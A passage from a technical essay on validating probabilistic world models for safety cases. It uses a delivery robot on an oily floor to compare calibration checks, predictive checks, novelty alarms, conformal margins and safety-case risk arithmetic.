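The engineers repeat this many times and plot the counts in a histogram. If the software is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, and about 99% of the bars should stay inside a band that allows for chance. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean that the posteriors are too narrow. If the approximation for the mopped corridors were equally narrow on every simulated data set, 47% of the counts would fall in the outermost tenth of the range. The engineers need many repetitions because a correct posterior sometimes misses the truth and one that is far too wide nearly always contains it.

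Some faults still go undetected. If the delivery robot's software ignored its sensor and always gave a wet floor a probability of 0.1, it would pass, since 10% of the simulated floors are wet. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can catch this fault by also ranking how well each sample predicts the data. It also notes that errors in opposite directions can cancel, and that a fault affecting only a small part of the prior can disappear in the average.

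Posterior SBC, the method Säilynoja and colleagues propose, focuses the test on the data at hand. The software draws parameter values from the posterior given the real data, simulates further data from each draw, and infers the values again from the real and simulated data together. In one example, with 50 groups of five measurements, posterior SBC detected a fault that ordinary SBC missed even after many repetitions. In another, ordinary SBC indicated a problem that didn't arise with the real data. Posterior SBC is especially useful for amortized inference, where the network is so fast that the test takes almost no computing time. Säilynoja and colleagues say amortized inference had no practical check of this kind before.

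Both versions take their simulated data from the model, so they can't show that the model is right. Talts and colleagues say that the calibration "is limited exclusively to the computational aspect of our analysis". Engineers can remove this limit by using real cases with known answers. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) did this with 1,000 such cases for each of two tasks. In one, networks trained only on simulations failed the test, while methods that also learned from real cases came close to passing. In the other, a wind tunnel task, every method fell short. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) uses a method that takes less effort, simulating the data from a different model to see how far the inference goes wrong. The robot's engineers could simulate oily floors in this way, but only if they had already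 identified oil as a possible problem.

### Does the model fit the data?

Posterior predictive checks test whether the model fits the data. The software draws hypotheses from the posterior, simulates a data set from each, and compares the simulated data with the real data on a chosen figure, such as the number of glossy readings. If the real figure is outside the range that covers, say, 99% of the simulations, the model doesn't fit.

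The check fits and tests the model on the same data, which Säilynoja and colleagues warn can make the result too optimistic. Suppose the engineers let the software adjust how often a dry floor looks glossy. On an unfamiliar floor that looks glossy 35% of the time, the software would learn a rate near 35%, and its simulations would match the readings. The model would pass while still predicting a collision rate of 0.1%, which the check had not tested.

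Testing on held-out data avoids this double use. The engineers fit the model to part of the data and count how many of the remaining results fall inside its 95% intervals. With 1,000 held-out results, a good model should score between about 93.6% and 96.4%. The overconfident braking model from earlier would score about 49%, so a few dozen stops would be enough to reveal the problem. But the score is an average, so it can hide poor predictions in some conditions. If a tenth of the test stops are on wet floors, a model whose intervals contain 98.9% of results on dry floors and only 60% on wet ones still scores 95%.

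Scoring rules measure how well each forecast matches the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with a collision counted as 1 and a safe crossing as 0. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and on average a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability. Even perfect forecasts of a random event score above zero, so neither score has a pass mark, and engineers can only use them to compare models.

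The choice of score matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose the true collision rate is 2%. A model that forecasts 2% gets an average Brier score of 0.01960, and one that forecasts 0.1% gets 0.01996. The second model understates the risk by a factor of 20, but its score is only about 2% worse. The logarithmic score separates the two much more clearly, with 0.098 for the first model and 0.139 for the second.

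### Has the world changed?

A novelty alarm is meant to go off when a situation is unlike anything in the data used to build the model. One design sounds the alarm whenever the model gives an observation an unusually low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail completely. A generative neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, gave photographs of house numbers a far higher probability density than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 photographs took an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher density. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2^3,300 in density.

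Two other types of generative network showed the same error. But a network trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

Strange data can be too probable to trigger an alarm. For example, when the delivery robot is on a dry floor, the most probable sequence of 50 readings from its gloss sensor is 50 matte ones. That sequence is 59,049 times as probable as any particular sequence with five glossy readings. But about two million sequences have exactly five glossy readings, so the robot nearly always records a few. A broken sensor that outputs only "matte" therefore produces the most probable sequence and does not trigger the alarm.

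*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed an alarm that goes off when the probability is unusually low or unusually high. It would catch the broken sensor, because only 0.5% of dry floors give 50 matte readings in a row. But the paper also reports cases where the alarm can't work. For example, a network trained on photographs of celebrities' faces gave CIFAR-10 images much the same probabilities as new faces.

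Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews the main explanations, including errors in the estimated probabilities and the influence of low-level detail that has little to do with an image's content. Its own method looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal variables instead of relying on the image's probability.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the problem extends beyond one pair of image collections. Many kinds of network assign smooth, simple images a higher density than busy ones, even within a single collection. In one network, the images' density ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking by how well they compress. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained networks on a single complicated image, and a popular correction for complexity did not remove it. One network, DINOv2,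 ranked the images quite differently from most of the others, perhaps because it was trained on much larger images.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes a fix that needs no retraining. The method disturbs an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, which lowers the probability of unfamiliar ones. It still worked when the network received noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored images.

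This evidence is mainly about neural networks that model images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the problem is much rarer in tabular data, which is closer to the short lists of labelled variables in many explicit models. The broken gloss sensor shows that a simple explicit model can still have the problem.

A second kind of alarm goes off when the model is uncertain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits, not whether any of them does. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks with alarms set to go off on 5% of familiar images, and on average the alarms based on uncertainty missed more than 60%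 of unfamiliar ones.

Bayesian methods don't solve this. As the training data grow, the posterior concentrates and the model becomes less uncertain about everything, including things it has never encountered. The robot on the oily floor, for example, became almost certain that the floor was dry. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a Bayesian classifier became worse at spotting unfamiliar images as the number of familiar images in its training data grew. This is a problem for Bengio's hope that a Scientist AI would become less confident in unfamiliar situations.

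Li and colleagues also tried adding a class for everything else. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. To calculate the probability that an observation comes from somewhere new, a system needs the probability of making that observation in the new place. The robot's engineers had to invent that same figure for "anything else".

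### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a model's forecasts a margin of error based on its past mistakes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the method. The robot's engineers could record 99 stops that they hadn't used to fit the braking model and take the 95th smallest prediction error as the margin. The prediction error for the next stop then has at least a 95% chance of falling within that margin. For the faulty braking model, the margin would be about 6 cm instead of the 2 cm that the model implies.

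This works however bad the model is. The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new stops doesn't change their joint probability. When this assumption fails, it is usually because conditions drift over time or because results close together in time or space resemble each other (*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, 2022). The 95% is also an average over all situations, so coverage can still be poor on wet floors.

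Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of data. With 99 stops, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1%, and guaranteeing one in a million would take 999,999 stops.

Even a small change in the world can ruin a very strict guarantee. According to a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a guarantee weakens by at most ρ if no set of outcomes has changed in probability by more than ρ. If 1% of floors are now of a new kind, ρ could be as high as 0.01. A 95% guarantee could then fall to 94%, a minor loss, but a permitted error rate of one in a million could rise to just over 1%.

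Engineers can allow for change in advance by widening the margin. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this and overrides the controller if any outcome within the wider margin would break a safety rule. The protection holds only up to a stated amount of change, which somebody has to choose. The system's own updates can also cause change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins alters how the agents behave, which may alter their prediction errors and invalidate the guarantee behind the margins. The paper adds a correction for this effect.

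Conformal prediction can also set the threshold of a novelty alarm. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a neural world model only on a robot's successful runs. They set the alarm to go off when the model's uncertainty was higher than in a chosen share, such as 90%, of other successful runs. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block into place, uncertainty was generally higher when they changed the block's colour or halved or removed its friction. On recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in data centres, the system detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

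The friction result is encouraging for a robot that might meet oil, but Cao and Bansal's simulated car entered a slippery zone without any rise in disagreement among its predictors. Whether uncertainty reveals a slippery surface seems to depend on how the system measures that uncertainty. The conformal threshold limits false alarms to at most 10% of successful runs, but it doesn't guarantee an alarm in any failed run. Ward and colleagues add that worn parts, drifting sensors or a new operator can invalidate even that limit.

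### The tests on an oily floor

Suppose the delivery robot takes 50 readings on an oily floor, which looks glossy 35% of the time. SBC detects no problem because it doesn't use those readings. It tests the software only on dry and wet floors simulated from the robot's own prior, and the software's calculations for those are correct.

The model fails a posterior predictive check. The posterior puts almost all its probability on a dry floor, so simulated sets of 50 readings contain about 5 glossy ones on average, and only 2.5% of the sets contain 10 or more. The observed set contains about 17, and a dry floor would produce that many or more with a probability of about 4 in a million.

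| Test | What counts as a pass | What it misses | Result on the oily floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Below 1.01 with at least four chains | Hypotheses that no chain reaches | Passes |
| Pareto k | Below about 0.7 | Narrow approximations that the weights could correct | Passes |
| SBC, ordinary or posterior | All counts about equally common | Everything outside the model | Passes |
| Posterior predictive check | Real figure within the simulated range | Anything the chosen figure doesn't measure | Fails |
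| Held-out coverage | About 95% of results inside 95% intervals | Poor results in small groups | Passes if few test floors were oily |
| Logarithmic score | None, only a comparison | Conditions missing from the test data | 0.87 per reading, against 0.33 on dry floors |
| Low-probability alarm | Probability above a threshold | Strange data that look simple | Goes off |
| Conformal margin for braking | Set to cover 95% of stops | Changes in the world | No warning, and the guarantee lapses |

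The failed check shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Sunlight or a worn sensor could produce the same 17 readings. The check also depends on how often the oil looks glossy. If it looked glossy only 20% of the time, the robot would record 10 or more glossy readings on just 56% of oily floors. If it looked glossy 10% of the time, like a dry floor, no test of the gloss readings could detect the oil.

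Before the robot has encountered oil, every test passes, including the predictive check, because the data contain only dry and wet floors. If one floor in 1,000 is oily, a trial on 100 floors has a 90% chance of including none. An alarm could catch the first spill during use, but only if the robot takes enough readings before it crosses. One reading is not enough, because glossy and matte readings are both common on ordinary floors. With ten readings, the engineers could set the alarm to go off when four or five are glossy, which is unusual for both dry and wet floors. It would go off falsely on 1.5% of ordinary floors and catch 39% of oily ones.

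### How much can testing prove?

The most direct evidence of safety is a long run without accidents. The earlier rule for model errors applies here too. After n independent trials without an accident, engineers can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

To support a claim of one failure in a million trials, a test needs about three million trials without a failure. A robot that crosses 500 floors a day would take 16 years to complete these trials, and a fleet of 100 would take two months. If there is one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials. A system that only just meets the claim has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million trials, so a system must be much safer than the claim to have a good chance of passing. Even a system ten times safer would fail the test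 about a quarter of the time.

The trials must also be independent. Three million crossings of the same 300 floors provide plenty of evidence about those floors, but as evidence about floors in general they are closer to 300 trials, so up to 1% of other floors could still be dangerous.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft. Testing that directly would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Simulation is much faster, but the paper warns that differences between the simulator and the real world can make a system look safer than it is. The 3/n rule then bounds the accident rate in the simulator. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may at least come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned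 simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalizes.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the robot's model gives a probability of one in a million for a serious accident during a month's work. That figure assumes that the model is adequate, and the safety case has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

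total risk = P(adequate) × risk if adequate + P(inadequate) × risk if inadequate

If the engineers have 1% doubt about the model, and the risk would be 5% if it failed, the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the calculated figure. Improving the calculated risk to one in a billion would hardly change this total, but halving the doubt would halve it.

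*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) made this argument about reports on catastrophic risks, including the risk that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. It uses "adequate" to mean accurate enough for the purpose, since every model is wrong in some detail. The earlier bound of (1 − e)^n also allowed for model error, but it treated every departure from the model as potentially fatal.

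Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is extremely low, doubt about the model suggests that the true risk is higher, because almost any alternative value is higher. They agree that in general, such doubt could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

The 1% is harder to defend because it is a judgement, not a measurement. As a rough guide, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They consider this a lower limit on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. This is weak evidence about a robot's world model, but it makes a doubt of one in a million look implausibly low.

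Doubt about a safety claim can come from the background theory, the model built from it, or the calculation. R-hat, Pareto k and simulation-based calibration reduce only the doubt about the calculation. If the doubt is 0.1% for the theory, 0.9% for the model and 0.1% for the calculation, perfect results on all three tests remove only about a tenth of the total. Predictive checks and held-out data reduce the doubt about the model, but only for conditions that occurred in the data.

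### What could reduce the doubt

Engineers can narrow the domain of use. If the robot works only in offices, away from kitchens and garages, it is less likely to encounter oil. They can also monitor the model's assumptions while the robot works and give the robot a safe fallback, such as stopping and calling for help. Monitoring and a fallback do not reduce doubt about the model, but they reduce the harm when it fails. Finally, an independent team can look for omissions in the model.

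The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how much these measures might achieve. The assumptions are that the monitor catches 90% of the model's failures and that the fallback then leaves a risk of one in 10,000.

| Measures taken so far | Doubt about the model | Risk if the model fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 500 in a million |
| Narrower domain | 0.2% | 5% | 101 in a million |
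| Monitor and fallback added | 0.2% | 0.5% | 11 in a million |
| Independent review added | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6 in a million |

The total is now about 80 times lower than at the start but still six times the calculated risk. The monitor and fallback reduce it the most. The engineers could test the 90% figure by asking a separate team to invent hazards that the model's builders never considered, such as soap, sawdust or a loose tile. If the monitor caught all 30 hazards, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate at no more than about 10%, provided real hazards resemble the invented ones.

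The fallback needs its own evidence. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a robot that has already reached the oil may slide. People may also learn to ignore a monitor that goes off too often.

A second safety argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments with 1% doubt each would both fail only once in 10,000 cases, which would cut the robot's total risk from 500 to 6 in a million. But if both arguments use the same list of floors, both omit oil and the second adds very little.

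### Recent proposals

Several groups are trying to build world models that meet the needs of a safety case. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that accurate prediction isn't enough to support one. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case has to establish what happens when visibility gets worse during a journey, which is a causal question. It also has to establish whether the vehicle is still within the conditions for which engineers tested it, and most current world models leave those conditions out.

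*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four colleagues, 2026) proposes models that combine causes, probabilities and strict rules in a form that software can check. Each model describes the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. Engineers would use the same model to look for hazards, derive safety requirements and monitor the system in operation. The examples come from autonomous driving. Using one model throughout should prevent different teams from working with conflicting assumptions, which Zou and colleagues consider a serious problem at present. However, a hazard missing from the model is also missing from the hazard analysis, the requirements and the monitor.

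York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has also published a template for whole safety cases, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, the template covers the people and organizations around an AI system as well as the technology. For the delivery robot, that might include whether cleaners report spills and who responds when the robot calls for help.

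*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes separating the world model from the safety filter that blocks dangerous actions. The model passes its predictions, its uncertainty and any assumptions it can't confirm to the filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the action. When current evidence doesn't support an assumption, the system gathers more information, hands over the decision or doesn't act. This separation is sensible because an error in the model doesn't automatically disable the filter. But the filter can still allow a dangerous action if nobody has listed the assumption that fails.

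He and colleagues propose "provable probabilistic safety". They would prove that a self-driving car's average failure rate over all the situations it meets is below a stated limit, then lower that limit over time, because they consider it unrealistic to prove that the car will never crash. Each field would set its own limit. For self-driving cars, they cite a survey in which half the respondents would accept a crash rate of 5 in 10 million per head of population. Statistical methods could support the proof, making it more practical than checking every possible situation.

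The average depends on how often each situation occurs, so the proof needs a model of those frequencies. He and colleagues suggest using real data for things the system doesn't influence, such as the weather, and assuming a reasonable worst case for things it does, such as how other people react. The worst-case assumption is a good way to handle reactions nobody can predict, but the frequencies can still be wrong. If the risk limit were one in a billion, as for aircraft, and a wrong model carried a 5% risk, the probability that the model is wrong would have to be below 2 in 100 million.
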